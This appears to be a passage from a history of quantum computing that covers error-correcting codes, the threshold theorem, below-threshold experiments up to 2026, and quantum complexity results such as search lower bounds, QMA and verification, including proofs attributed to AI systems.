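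The NSF followed part of the workshop's advice, and in 2000 it funded an institute at Caltech, which Caltech announced as part of a $90 million initiative in information technology. The mission agencies moved further towards large teams with fixed milestones, and their 2004 call left much less room for small experiments on established hardware than their earlier calls had.

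## Error correction and the threshold theorem

When the Army Research Office advertised for proposals in October 1995, the best argument against paying for a quantum computer was that errors would ruin any long computation. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, had made this argument in May 1994 at the Santa Fe Institute, at the same conference where Vazirani presented Shor's algorithm. Without error correction, a computation of N steps will probably succeed only if the chance of an error in each step is below about 1/N. Factoring a number of cryptographic size takes about a billion steps, so each step would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion. Shor recalls that experimental physicists considered this absolutely impossible.

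Engineers already knew how to build reliable ordinary computers from unreliable parts. They could save the state of a computation at intervals and return to it after a failure, run several copies and take the majority result, or store the data in an error-correcting code. All of these methods seem to require copying, and the no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state. A device that correctly copies 0 and 1 would turn the qubit a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into the entangled pair a|00⟩ + b|11⟩, not two independent copies. Reading the qubit to copy its value would destroy the superposition.

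The critics understood the hardware well. William Unruh, a theorist in Vancouver, published an analysis of decoherence in 1995. Preskill quotes Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who ran experiments on single atoms and photons in Paris, as calling the quantum computer the computer scientist's dream and "the experimenter's nightmare". Haroche later shared a Nobel Prize with Wineland for learning to control individual quantum systems.

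### Correcting errors without reading the data

The simplest error-correcting code stores a bit three times and takes a majority vote. The quantum version uses two controlled-NOT gates and two fresh qubits to turn a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. This does not violate the no-cloning theorem, because the three qubits together hold only one qubit's worth of information.

Suppose one of the three qubits then flips. Measuring each qubit to find the majority value would destroy a and b, so the computer checks only whether pairs of qubits agree. To compare qubits 1 and 2, it applies a controlled-NOT from each of them to a spare qubit that starts in state 0. The spare ends in state 0 if the two agree and in state 1 if they differ, and the computer measures only the spare. Both parts of the superposition give the same result, so the measurement leaves a and b unchanged. Comparing two pairs is enough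 to find the flipped qubit.

| Which qubit flipped | Strings now in the superposition | Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 000 and 111 | agree | agree |
| 1 | 100 and 011 | differ | agree |
| 2 | 010 and 101 | differ | differ |
| 3 | 001 and 110 | agree | differ |

With a well-designed code, a measurement can reveal the error without revealing anything about the stored state. Brun's *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) describes this as the insight that makes the subject possible. Physicists call the measurement results the error syndrome. The three-qubit code fails only if two or more qubits flip. If each has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, that happens about 0.03 per cent of the time.

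Real errors are often small drifts rather than complete flips. An analogue machine cannot correct such drifts, but a quantum computer can, by measuring the syndrome. A qubit that has drifted slightly is in a superposition of "no error" and "flipped", with a small amplitude on "flipped". The measurement collapses this superposition to one of the two. Usually the drift disappears, and occasionally it becomes a full flip that the computer can find and undo.

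The three-qubit code makes another kind of error, the phase flip, about three times as likely. A phase flip reverses the sign of b, and a phase flip on any of the three qubits does this to the whole encoded state. Asher Peres had described the same code in 1985, but he wanted to use quantum parts for classical computing, where phases do not matter.

Shor realised that the Hadamard gate turns bit flips into phase flips and vice versa. Applying it to all three qubits of the bit-flip code gives a code that corrects phase flips but makes bit flips three times as likely. He then combined the two codes into a nine-qubit code, which he published in 1995. It encodes a qubit in the phase-flip code, then encodes each of the resulting three qubits in the bit-flip code. Leaving out a constant factor, the logical 0 is three blocks of |000⟩ + |111⟩, and the logical 1 is three blocks of |000⟩ − |111⟩. Six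 comparisons inside the blocks find a bit flip, and two comparisons between blocks find a changed sign. Since any error on a single qubit is a combination of a bit flip, a phase flip, both or neither, the code can correct all such errors.

Shorter codes followed within about a year. Shor and, independently, Andrew Steane found a seven-qubit code based on Richard Hamming's classical code. Hamming's code corrects bit flips, and a suitable superposition of its codewords is unchanged by the Hadamard transform, so the same checks work for phase flips. Shor and his colleague Robert Calderbank extended the idea to many pairs of classical codes, as did Steane, and the resulting codes are called CSS codes after their initials. Groups at Los Alamos and IBM each used a computer search to find a five-qubit code, the shortest that can correct an arbitrary error on one qubit.

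The five-qubit code clearly had some structure, but nobody knew what it was. Shor used algebra software to count its symmetries and got 5,160,960, the size of a group that his colleague Neil Sloane had found in another project. The two groups turned out to be identical, and investigating why led Shor, Sloane and their colleagues to the theory of stabilizer codes, which Daniel Gottesman discovered at the same time. A stabilizer code is defined by a list of checks that give known results when there are no errors. Its distance, d, is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can turn one valid state into another without changing the result of any check. A code of distance 3 corrects any one error, distance 5 any two, and distance 7 any three.

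### Computing with faulty gates

These codes could protect a stored qubit if the gates used for correction were perfect. In a real computer, those gates would add errors of their own. The computer would also have to operate on encoded data, because a decoded qubit has no protection.

In 1996, Shor worked out how to apply some gates to encoded qubits while limiting the spread of errors. With certain CSS codes, a computer can apply a controlled-NOT to two logical qubits, each encoded in a block of physical qubits, by applying one between the first physical qubit of each block, another between the second of each, and so on. An error can then spread from one block to the other but not within a block, where the code could not correct a second error. This works for the Clifford gates, a group that includes the controlled-NOT, the Hadamard and the phase gate. Clifford gates alone are not enough,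 however, because an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of them.

Adding one gate from outside the Clifford group makes the gate set universal. Shor chose the Toffoli gate, which flips a third qubit if the first two are both 1. His method prepares a special encoded state separately, checks it, and then uses it up to perform the gate on the data with Clifford operations and measurements. If the state fails the check, the computer can discard it before it interacts with the data.

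Shor's construction allowed about e^(c/ε^(1/4)) gates at an error rate of ε per operation, where c is a constant. A computation of N gates therefore required an error rate proportional to 1/(log N)^4. This was far less demanding than 1/N, but Shor had hoped to prove more, since longer computations still needed hardware with lower error rates.

### The threshold theorem

The threshold theorem removed that requirement. Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or in Jerusalem, and Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek at Los Alamos, proved it by repeatedly nesting Shor's construction inside itself. Alexei Kitaev, working in Russia, found another approach using codes laid out on a surface. According to Preskill, the result was established by the end of 1996. Aharonov and Ben-Or presented their proof at STOC in 1997.

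According to the threshold theorem, a quantum computer with an error rate below a fixed threshold can run a computation of any length with as small a chance of failure as the user wants. The extra qubits and gates grow only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length.

The original proofs assume that errors on different qubits and at different times are independent, or nearly so, and that the error rate does not rise as the machine gets bigger. The computer must operate on many qubits at once, because idle qubits decay, and it needs a supply of fresh qubits throughout the computation to remove errors. The classical computer that interprets the syndromes must be reliable and fast.

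The central calculation is short. Take a code that corrects any one error, and replace each gate in a program with its fault-tolerant version, followed by a round of error correction. There are now many places where something can fail, but one failure does no harm. Let A be the number of pairs of places where two failures together would cause a logical error. If each place fails independently with probability p, the encoded gate fails with probability of at most about

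p₁ = A p²

Encoding helps if p₁ is smaller than p, which is true when p is below 1/A. The threshold, p_th, is therefore 1/A, and the formula becomes

p₁ = p²/p_th = p_th (p/p_th)²

Now treat these encoded gates as the parts of a larger machine, and encode them again in the same way. Their failure rate is p₁, so

p₂ = p₁²/p_th = p_th (p/p_th)⁴

Every further level squares the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. After k levels,

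p_k = p_th (p/p_th)^(2^k)

Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to about 10,000 harmful pairs of fault locations, or roughly 140 locations in all. Suppose also that the hardware uses the seven-qubit code and has an error rate ten times lower than the threshold, p = 10⁻⁵.

| Levels of encoding | Error rate per logical gate | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
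| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 7 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 49 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 343 |

With two levels of concatenation, a computation of a billion gates would still have about ten logical errors, while a third level would reduce the chance of even one to about one in a thousand. The qubit counts include only the data qubits, not the additional ones used to measure syndromes.

Above the threshold, encoding raises the error rate. If p is 2 × 10⁻⁴, the rate becomes 4 × 10⁻⁴ after one level of encoding, 1.6 × 10⁻³ after two, and about 2.6 × 10⁻² after three.

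### What changed for funders

Before the theorem, a laboratory that cut its gates' error rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 could run computations of about 1,000 steps instead of 100, still far short of the billion that factoring needed. With a threshold, the same improvement might bring the error rate below it, after which longer computations would mostly require more qubits. That is still a very expensive problem, but engineers know how to work on it, and a funder can check progress towards a fixed error rate.

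The first Army call came before the theorem, so the theorem cannot explain why the mission agencies got involved, but it helps to explain what they asked for later. The 2004 call required large teams to design a logical qubit, and the roadmap's goals for 2007 and 2012 were both for error correction. Without a threshold, these aims would not have made much sense as steps towards a large quantum computer. Shor credits the theorem with an outburst of research into how to build one.

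By 1997, theorists had proved that long quantum computations are possible if the noise is weak enough and has the right form. This answered the objection that the no-cloning theorem ruled out error correction in principle. The proof could not show that any real device had noise of that form, or that the noise would keep that form in a machine with thousands of qubits. Only experiments could settle those questions, and nobody had hardware good enough to run them.

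### How the threshold rose

In the late 1990s, theorists often estimated a threshold of around 10⁻⁴, the value used in the worked example, for machines in which any two qubits could interact. Many real devices allow gates only between neighbouring qubits, so they have to move data around, which adds errors. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) cites threshold estimates of 10⁻⁵ or lower for earlier codes on such layouts.

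Kitaev's surface code did much better. It places the data qubits on a square grid and checks only small groups of neighbours, four in the interior and two at the edges. An isolated error changes the results of the checks next to it. A logical error requires a chain of errors that crosses the patch, or one long enough that the decoder, the program that interprets the syndromes, chooses the wrong correction. Designers increase protection by widening the patch instead of nesting codes. A patch of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits, or 17 for distance 3, 49 for distance 5 and 97 for distance 7.

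The 2010 paper put the surface code's threshold at about 0.75 per cent, which was already above the error rates in some experiments. *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) gives a range from 0.502 to 1.140 per cent per gate, depending on which of the usual noise models the simulation uses. An introductory guide, *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), gives an upper bound of about 10.9 per cent, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it leaves out faults in the checks themselves.

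In about a decade, theory and simulation alone raised the error rate that could be tolerated by machines whose qubits interact only with their neighbours by a factor of between a hundred and a thousand. This probably helped the field as much as any single improvement in the hardware.

### The argument about correlated noise

The theorem did not convince everyone. In 2019, Brun wrote that a handful of prominent sceptics remained, including the mathematician Gil Kalai and the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov.

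Kalai disputed the step from p to p². Two errors have probability p² only if they are independent. He conjectured that errors on highly entangled qubits would tend to occur together, so that many qubits would sometimes fail at once. Error-correcting codes are highly entangled states, and for most of the field's history nobody had made a large one to see how it behaved. Kalai later added that small noisy machines are too weak computationally to reach the quality that error correction needs, so attempts to cross the threshold would fail.

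Even a small fraction of correlated errors can cause more failures than independent errors do. In the worked example, suppose one error in a thousand hits two qubits of the same block. Such double errors would occur at a rate of 10⁻⁸ at each of about 140 places, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ in total, compared with 10⁻⁶ from independent errors. Another level of encoding could still deal with these double errors, but not with bursts that hit many blocks at once. Such bursts would set a minimum error rate that adding qubits would not lower.

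Dyakonov's objection is broader. He points out that the state of 1,000 qubits has about 10³⁰⁰ continuous amplitudes, and doubts that anyone could control so many quantities. He also objects that the theorem's assumptions never hold exactly in a laboratory, and that its supporters have not established how closely a laboratory must meet them.

The point about amplitudes seems weak. A thousand tossed coins also have about 10³⁰⁰ possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and nobody has to control those probabilities one by one. The experimenter controls the gates, whose number grows with the size of the circuit, and syndrome measurements turn small drifts into errors that the code can fix.

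The complaint about inexact assumptions was fair, and theorists have worked on it. In 2005 and 2006, Barbara Terhal and Guido Burkard; Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill; and others extended the theorem to noise with memory and to correlated noise, as long as the correlations are weak and fall off quickly enough with distance. Systematic errors, in which every gate turns its qubit slightly too far in the same direction, were harder to treat in codes like Kitaev's because their amplitudes can add up. *Proof of a positive coherent-error threshold for topological quantum codes* (2026) establishes that such codes have a threshold for these errors too.

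None of these proofs refutes Kalai, because he denies that real noise meets their conditions. The usual reply is that noise comes from stray fields, imperfect pulses and other local causes, which have no evident way of depending on how entangled the qubits are. This makes his conjecture unlikely, but the way to test it is to build larger codes and see whether they work.

### Crossing the threshold

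Experimenters can test whether hardware is below threshold by storing a logical qubit in codes of increasing distance and checking whether it lasts longer. In theory, the surface code's logical error rate is roughly proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold and d is the code distance. Increasing d by two should therefore divide the logical error rate by a constant factor, Λ (lambda), of about p_th/p. If Λ is greater than 1, the hardware is below threshold.

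Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, ran this test on Willow, a 105-qubit superconducting chip. Their largest code, of distance 7, used 49 data qubits, 48 qubits for the checks and 4 to remove leakage, which occurs when a qubit leaves its two working states for a higher-energy one. They compared it with nine distance-3 patches and four distance-5 patches on the same chip, so that the result would not depend on one unusually good or bad region. Runs lasted up to 250 cycles of error correction.

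Each increase in distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, to 0.143 per cent per cycle at distance 7. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit. As the team deliberately added errors, the curves for the three code sizes converged and crossed at about the same point, beyond which the larger codes did worse. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee called the work the first clear-cut demonstration of repeated error correction below threshold.

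The experiment stored a qubit but did not compute with it, and *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) notes that the distance-7 data was decoded afterwards. A separate test on a 72-qubit chip decoded syndromes in real time at distance 5, with a delay of 63 microseconds. Each cycle took 1.1 microseconds, so the decoder had to process nearly a million rounds of syndromes a second.

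In December 2025 a group at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) also got below threshold at distance 7 on a 107-qubit superconducting chip, with a Λ of 1.40. Quantum Computing Report calls this a "break-even" milestone, but that term normally means that the logical qubit outlasts the best physical qubit, and according to PostQuantum the group did not claim that.

Other hardware has passed similar tests. *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) reports below-threshold correction using up to 448 neutral atoms. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that, on an IBM chip available over the cloud, lengthening a patch from distance 3 to 6 in one direction cut the error rate for one type of stored state from 0.526 to 0.244 per cent per round. The other direction stayed at distance 3, so this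 is weaker evidence than Google's. The smallest code's error over five rounds also varied widely with its location on the chip, from 3.4 to 17.2 per cent across 88 positions.

The largest margin so far comes from trapped ions, the hardware that Cirac and Zoller proposed in 1994. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, used Quantinuum's 98-ion machine, Helios. Its two-qubit gates fail about 8 times in 10,000, according to *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026). Helios can move its ions so that any two can interact, which allowed the team to use colour codes, relatives of the surface code that make all Clifford gates easy.

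They stored logical qubits for 20 rounds at a time and saw 178 failures in 15,840 runs at distance 3, 17 in 21,600 at distance 5, and 3 in 29,000 at distance 7. This gives a Λ of about 12. With only three failures, the error rate at distance 7 could easily be off by a factor of nearly two.

| Experiment | Hardware | Λ | Error per cycle at distance 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | Superconducting | 2.14 | 0.143% |
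| USTC, 2025 | Superconducting | 1.40 | No comparable figure |
| Quantinuum, 2026 | Trapped ions | About 12 | About 0.0005% |

The difference in Λ greatly affects how many qubits a computer would need. Many applications need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁰, according to Google's paper. If Λ stayed at 2.14, a surface code would need a distance of about 51 to reach that rate, with about 5,200 physical qubits for each logical one. At a Λ of 12, a colour code would need a distance of about 17 and about 430 physical qubits. Both estimates assume that the error rate keeps falling at the same pace far beyond the sizes anyone has tested. The ions are also much slower. Their cycles appear to take several milliseconds, so a billion cycles would take a month or more, compared with less than 20 minutes on Google's chip.

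### Correlated errors in practice

These results are hard to reconcile with Kalai's prediction that error correction would fail to reach the required quality. But the experiments have also found plenty of correlated noise, sometimes serious. *Overcoming leakage in quantum error correction* (2023) reports that correlated errors from leakage challenge the feasibility of error correction. On Google's 72-qubit chip, removing leakage from the data qubits every cycle raised Λ by 35 per cent.

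Google's team looked for rarer events by running a simpler code on the same chip. This code corrects only one kind of error at a time but reaches distance 29. On an earlier chip, the error rate had stopped falling at about 10⁻⁶ because high-energy particles struck the chip every ten seconds or so and disturbed many qubits at once. Redesigning the superconducting junctions removed that floor. The new chip ran for 20 billion cycles and reached another floor at about 10⁻¹⁰, caused by six bursts of errors, about one an hour. Each burst affected some 30 neighbouring qubits for about 400 microseconds, and the team did not know why the bursts occurred.

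A later experiment looked for errors that persist over time. In *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), Google Quantum AI and collaborators used a patch whose checks must multiply to a known result. Repeating the checks for more cycles should make a wrong result exponentially less likely. The chance of a wrong result roughly halved with each cycle for about ten cycles, then fell by only about 10 per cent per cycle.

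The team traced the problem to qubits that had heated up to their third excited state. The chip's leakage removal worked well on the second excited state but had not been designed for the third, so these qubits kept corrupting nearby checks over successive cycles. A model built from separate measurements of the device reproduced the data without fitted parameters. A new circuit that deals with the heated qubits cut the error at 60 cycles about 100-fold, to at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. Bursts from ionising radiation set the remaining limit.

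The sceptics were right that correlated noise would matter, and it has mattered more as ordinary errors have become rarer. Where experimenters have found the cause, however, it has been an ordinary defect they could reduce, not a general effect of entanglement. Lavasani and colleagues found no significant correlations in their ion data beyond neighbouring rounds, but 29,000 runs are far too few to reveal an event as rare as Google's bursts. No machine has yet run enough error-corrected cycles to rule out an error floor below 10⁻¹⁰.

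### Computing on logical qubits

A computer also has to perform gates on its logical qubits without losing their protection. In the surface code this usually means merging, splitting and reshaping patches while the checks continue. In *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) used these operations at USTC to build a logical controlled-NOT, a Hadamard and a phase gate from a common set of steps. They ran each circuit 100,000 times and kept every result, whereas some earlier experiments had discarded runs with detected errors.

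The gates worked, but not well. The controlled-NOT had an average fidelity of 0.643, where 1 would be an ideal gate. It did entangle the two logical qubits, since all six test states had fidelities above 0.5, the maximum for unentangled states, though the lowest was only 0.550. The physical gates on such chips are far better. All the patches had distance 3. Zhu Xiaobo, one of the group's leaders, told 王 (2026), in *我国学者在量子纠错领域达到关键里程碑*, that according to simulations, physical errors would have to fall by about half before larger patches clearly improved the gates.

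Encoding already makes gates more reliable on Helios. Lavasani and colleagues ran long random sequences of two-qubit Clifford operations. Without encoding, each operation failed about 9.5 times in 10,000. Encoding reduced the failure rate to about 7 in 10,000 at distance 3 and about 0.7 in 10,000 at distance 5.

Clifford gates alone give no advantage over an ordinary computer. The standard remedy descends from Shor's Toffoli method: the computer prepares encoded "magic states" and uses them up to perform a non-Clifford gate. Lavasani and colleagues identify making good magic states below threshold as the main step left for their code. The decoder also has to run during the computation, because the step after each magic state is used depends on a corrected measurement.

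On 2 December 2026 Quantinuum announced a universal fault-tolerant computation on Helios with a decoder running in real time. According to the company's press release, which Ur Rehman (2026) published as *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*, the program's next step depended on the decoder's output at seven points, giving 128 possible paths. One of the codes encoded eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. In a separate benchmark, decoding reduced the error per layer of operations from 10.79 to 0.719 per cent. At that rate, a computation would run for about 140 layers on average before a logical error.

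## Quantum complexity theory

Quantum complexity theory relies less on physical assumptions than the threshold theorem, whose assumptions about noise only experiments could test. Researchers take the circuit model as given, whatever the qubits are made of, and study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

Research in quantum complexity theory was cheap. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) proved the best-known limit on quantum computers. Two of the four theorists worked at IBM and Microsoft, and the grants they acknowledged came from the National Science Foundation and two Canadian science funders, not from a code-breaking agency.

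### Classes of problems

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions and group them by what it takes to answer them.

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Do two numbers share a factor? |
| NP | Problems where an ordinary computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time | Can some choice of true and false satisfy a list of conditions? |
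| BQP | Problems a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error | Does N have a factor between 1 and k? |
| PSPACE | Problems an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in a game of limited length? |

The hardest problems in NP are the NP-complete ones. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The example in the table, satisfiability (SAT), is NP-complete, and so are many problems in scheduling and design. Factoring is in NP but probably isn't NP-complete, so Shor's algorithm does not solve the NP-complete problems.

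In 1993 Bernstein and Vazirani showed that BQP contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve quickly, even with random numbers, since measuring a qubit in an equal superposition gives a random bit. They also showed that BQP lies inside PSPACE. The amplitude of any final result is a sum over exponentially many paths through the circuit, and an ordinary computer can calculate one path's contribution at a time, add it to a running total and reuse the memory.

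Nobody had proved outright that quantum computers are faster than ordinary ones, because such a proof would also show that P and PSPACE are different, which theorists had been trying to prove since the 1970s. PSPACE contains every problem in BQP, so a BQP problem that ordinary computers cannot solve quickly would be in PSPACE but not in P. Proving that NP-complete problems are hard for quantum computers would be at least as difficult as proving that P and NP differ.

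On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and, later that day, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP about circuits that only add and multiply. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that theorists had treated the problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. P ≠ NP itself was still unproven.

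Theorists get around the obstacle by working with oracles, black-box functions like the one in Simon's problem. They can often prove a minimum number of times that an algorithm must call the function. These results may not carry over to real problems, which come with a formula or a list of conditions that an algorithm can inspect. Oracle results have misled theorists before. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle that made interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover, look fairly weak. Within two years Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that such proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE.

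### The limit on search

Bennett and colleagues gave a short proof that a quantum computer cannot search a black box by trying every answer at once and picking out the right one. A quantum computer that could do this would solve NP-complete problems quickly.

Suppose one of N boxes may hold a prize, and a quantum computer can look into the boxes in superposition k times.

1. Run the program with every box empty. In each query the squared amplitudes on all the boxes add up to at most 1, so over k queries they add up to at most k. Some box must therefore get a total of at most k/N.
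2. Put the prize in that box and run the program again. The two runs can differ only through the amplitude on that one box, which averages at most about 1/√N per query.
3. Each query can push the two quantum states apart by at most twice that amplitude. After k queries they are at most 2k/√N apart.
4. If that distance is small, measurements give nearly the same results in both runs, and the program cannot tell whether there is a prize. So k has to be on the order of √N.

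With a million boxes and 100 queries, the distance is at most 0.2, so a quantum computer has at most about a 4 per cent chance of detecting the prize without ever giving a false alarm. An ordinary computer's chance would be 0.01 per cent. The quantum computer still needs hundreds of queries to succeed reliably.

Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, gave a method that reaches this limit apart from a small constant factor. Lov Grover worked at Bell Labs, as Shor did. His algorithm starts with equal amplitudes on all the boxes and repeats two operations. The first reverses the sign of the amplitude on the winning box. The second reflects every amplitude about the average, so that a value below the average ends up equally far above it. With four boxes, one round is enough:

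| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 (prize) | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Reverse the sign on the prize | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| Reflect about the average, ¼ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a million boxes, each early round adds about 0.002 to the winning amplitude, and success is almost certain after about 785 rounds. The user has to stop then, because further rounds shrink the amplitude again, and it is back near zero after about 1,570. An ordinary search would take 500,000 looks on average.

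*Comparative Computational Strength of Quantum Oracles* cites a 1994 technical report from Turin for Bennett and colleagues' proof of the limit on quantum search speed. If that date is right, theorists knew how fast a quantum search could possibly be two years before Grover published the first one known to be faster than an ordinary search.

### NP-complete problems

For a SAT problem with 100 variables, Grover's algorithm reduces the number of evaluations from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁵. At a million evaluations a second, which would be very fast for an error-corrected machine, the search would still take nearly 30 years.

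Bennett and colleagues noted that they had not ruled out every fast quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems, only those that ignore the structure of the problem. Using that structure makes a practical difference. In 1999 Uwe Schöning found a classical algorithm for 3-SAT, in which each condition involves three variables, that takes about 1.33ⁿ steps for n variables. Grover's algorithm alone takes about 1.41ⁿ. Using Grover's algorithm to speed up Schöning's reduces the time to about 1.15ⁿ.

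In October 2026 AI systems showed how much an algorithm can gain by exploiting a problem's structure. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an ordinary algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many theorists had used as a starting assumption. It also beats Grover's algorithm at 3-SAT, but only on extremely large inputs. OpenAI had announced a similar algorithm a day earlier. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

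The most serious attempt to use a problem's structure on a quantum computer was adiabatic optimisation, which Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed in 2000. The machine starts in the lowest-energy state of a simple system. The operator then slowly changes the system into one whose lowest-energy state encodes the answer. The smaller the energy gap between the lowest state and the next one, the slower the change has to be.

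For a while it was unclear whether adiabatic quantum computing could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The lower bound for search did not apply, because the method uses the number of conditions each guess violates, not just whether the guess succeeds. ARDA's *Theory Component of the Quantum Information Processing and Quantum Computing Roadmap* (Lloyd, DiVincenzo et al., 2004) describes how theorists then found families of SAT problems on which the method takes exponential time, because the gap between the two lowest energy levels is exponentially small. The method might still do well on other instances, and D-Wave later based its business on that possibility.

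### Speedups that need structure

Bernstein and Vazirani also suspected that quantum computers could solve problems well outside NP. They conjectured that one of their black-box problems lay outside the polynomial hierarchy, a much larger family of classes that includes NP. An NP problem is to decide whether some string passes a test. At the next level, the problem is to decide whether some string passes for every possible second string, and each further level adds another string, alternating between "some" and "every". If P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P.

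The National Science Foundation's 1999 workshop listed the relationship between BQP and the polynomial hierarchy as an open question. In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal found an oracle relative to which BQP is not contained in the hierarchy. Their problem is to decide whether one black-box function closely resembles the Fourier transform of another or the two are unrelated. A quantum computer can do this with a few calls to the functions, because it can take the Fourier transform of a superposition directly.

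To show that the polynomial hierarchy cannot solve the problem, Raz and Tal used a translation from the 1980s that turns any algorithm in the hierarchy into a circuit of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers. The resemblance to be detected consists of very weak correlations spread over a huge number of pairs of values, and they proved that circuits this shallow barely respond to them. The result suggests that quantum computers would keep an advantage even if P equalled NP, but like all oracle results, it does not prove this.

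The black boxes in these problems all have a hidden pattern. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that without such a pattern, the large speedups disappear. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with an internal Claude model. The result concerns polynomials that map n bits to a number between 0 and 1. If a polynomial's value varies by a reasonable amount, at least one bit must have an influence on it of at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the polynomial's degree.

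The connection with quantum computing comes from a 1998 result that a quantum algorithm making T queries accepts with a probability given by a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential remaining bit until no influential bit is left. The polynomial is then almost constant, so the computer can determine the answer. This works for most inputs and takes only polynomially more queries than the quantum algorithm.

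Some commentators announced that quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem only rules out large speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data, and that he and most of his colleagues had not expected such speedups to exist. Shor's algorithm works on a periodic function, which is far from random. Simulating molecules doesn't usually involve a black box. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed that a quantum computer can have an exponential advantage on random data when the task is to find something rather than to answer yes or no.

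OpenAI's models closed a related question in October 2026. It concerns black-box problems that must be defined for every possible input, with no promise of a hidden pattern. Theorists already knew that an ordinary computer can solve these with at most about the fourth power of the number of queries a quantum computer needs, so exponential savings in queries require a promise about the input, as in Simon's problem. The new result gives a problem where the gap almost reaches the fourth power, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

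### Problems that are hard for quantum computers too

In 1999 Alexei Kitaev defined a quantum counterpart of NP, now called QMA. A problem is in QMA if a quantum computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, where the proof is a quantum state. Kitaev showed that the local Hamiltonian problem, which comes from physics, is one of the hardest in the class. In this problem, the energy of a system of qubits is a sum of terms that each involve only a few qubits, and the task is to decide whether the lowest possible energy is below one given value or above a slightly higher one.

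Kitaev's proof adapts the Cook–Levin theorem, which showed that SAT is NP-complete. Its proof turns a computation into a table with one row per step, and then into a list of local conditions requiring each row to follow from the one before. This method fails for quantum states because two entangled states can look identical on every small group of qubits and still differ as a whole. Kitaev instead used an idea from Feynman and put all the steps into one superposition, with an extra clock register to label them. Each energy term penalises a wrong starting state, a wrong step or a final answer of "no". A low-energy state exists only if there is a proof that the checker would accept.

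Physicists often name chemistry as the main use for quantum computers. A quantum computer can efficiently calculate how a system changes over time, as Seth Lloyd and others showed in 1996. But chemists often want the system's lowest-energy state, and Kitaev's theorem implies that a quantum computer probably cannot find it efficiently in the worst case. Real molecules may be much easier. OpenAI's October results include a proof that, in the lowest-energy states of two-dimensional systems with an energy gap, the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows only with the length of the boundary. This limits how complicated those states can be, but does not by itself give a fast way to find them.

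### Checking a machine stronger than the checker

Anyone can check the output of Shor's algorithm by multiplying the factors. But for most problems in BQP, nobody knows a short proof that an ordinary computer could check, and repeating the calculation on one would take exponentially long. A customer who rented a large quantum computer would therefore have to trust its operator. Some proposals for supervising AI systems start from the same problem, in which a weak checker must verify the work of a stronger machine.

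Around 2008, several theorists found methods for customers who have a little quantum equipment. In a scheme by Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi, the customer sends the operator single qubits in secretly chosen states. The instructions then look random to the operator, and the customer can hide test calculations among them.

Ben Reichardt, Falk Unger and Umesh Vazirani showed in 2012 that a customer with no quantum equipment could verify a quantum computation using two quantum machines. The scheme uses a game based on Bell's theorem. The customer sends each machine a random bit, and each sends a bit back. The machines win if their answers differ when both received a 1 and agree otherwise. They can win at most 75 per cent of the time without entanglement, and about 85.4 per cent with it.

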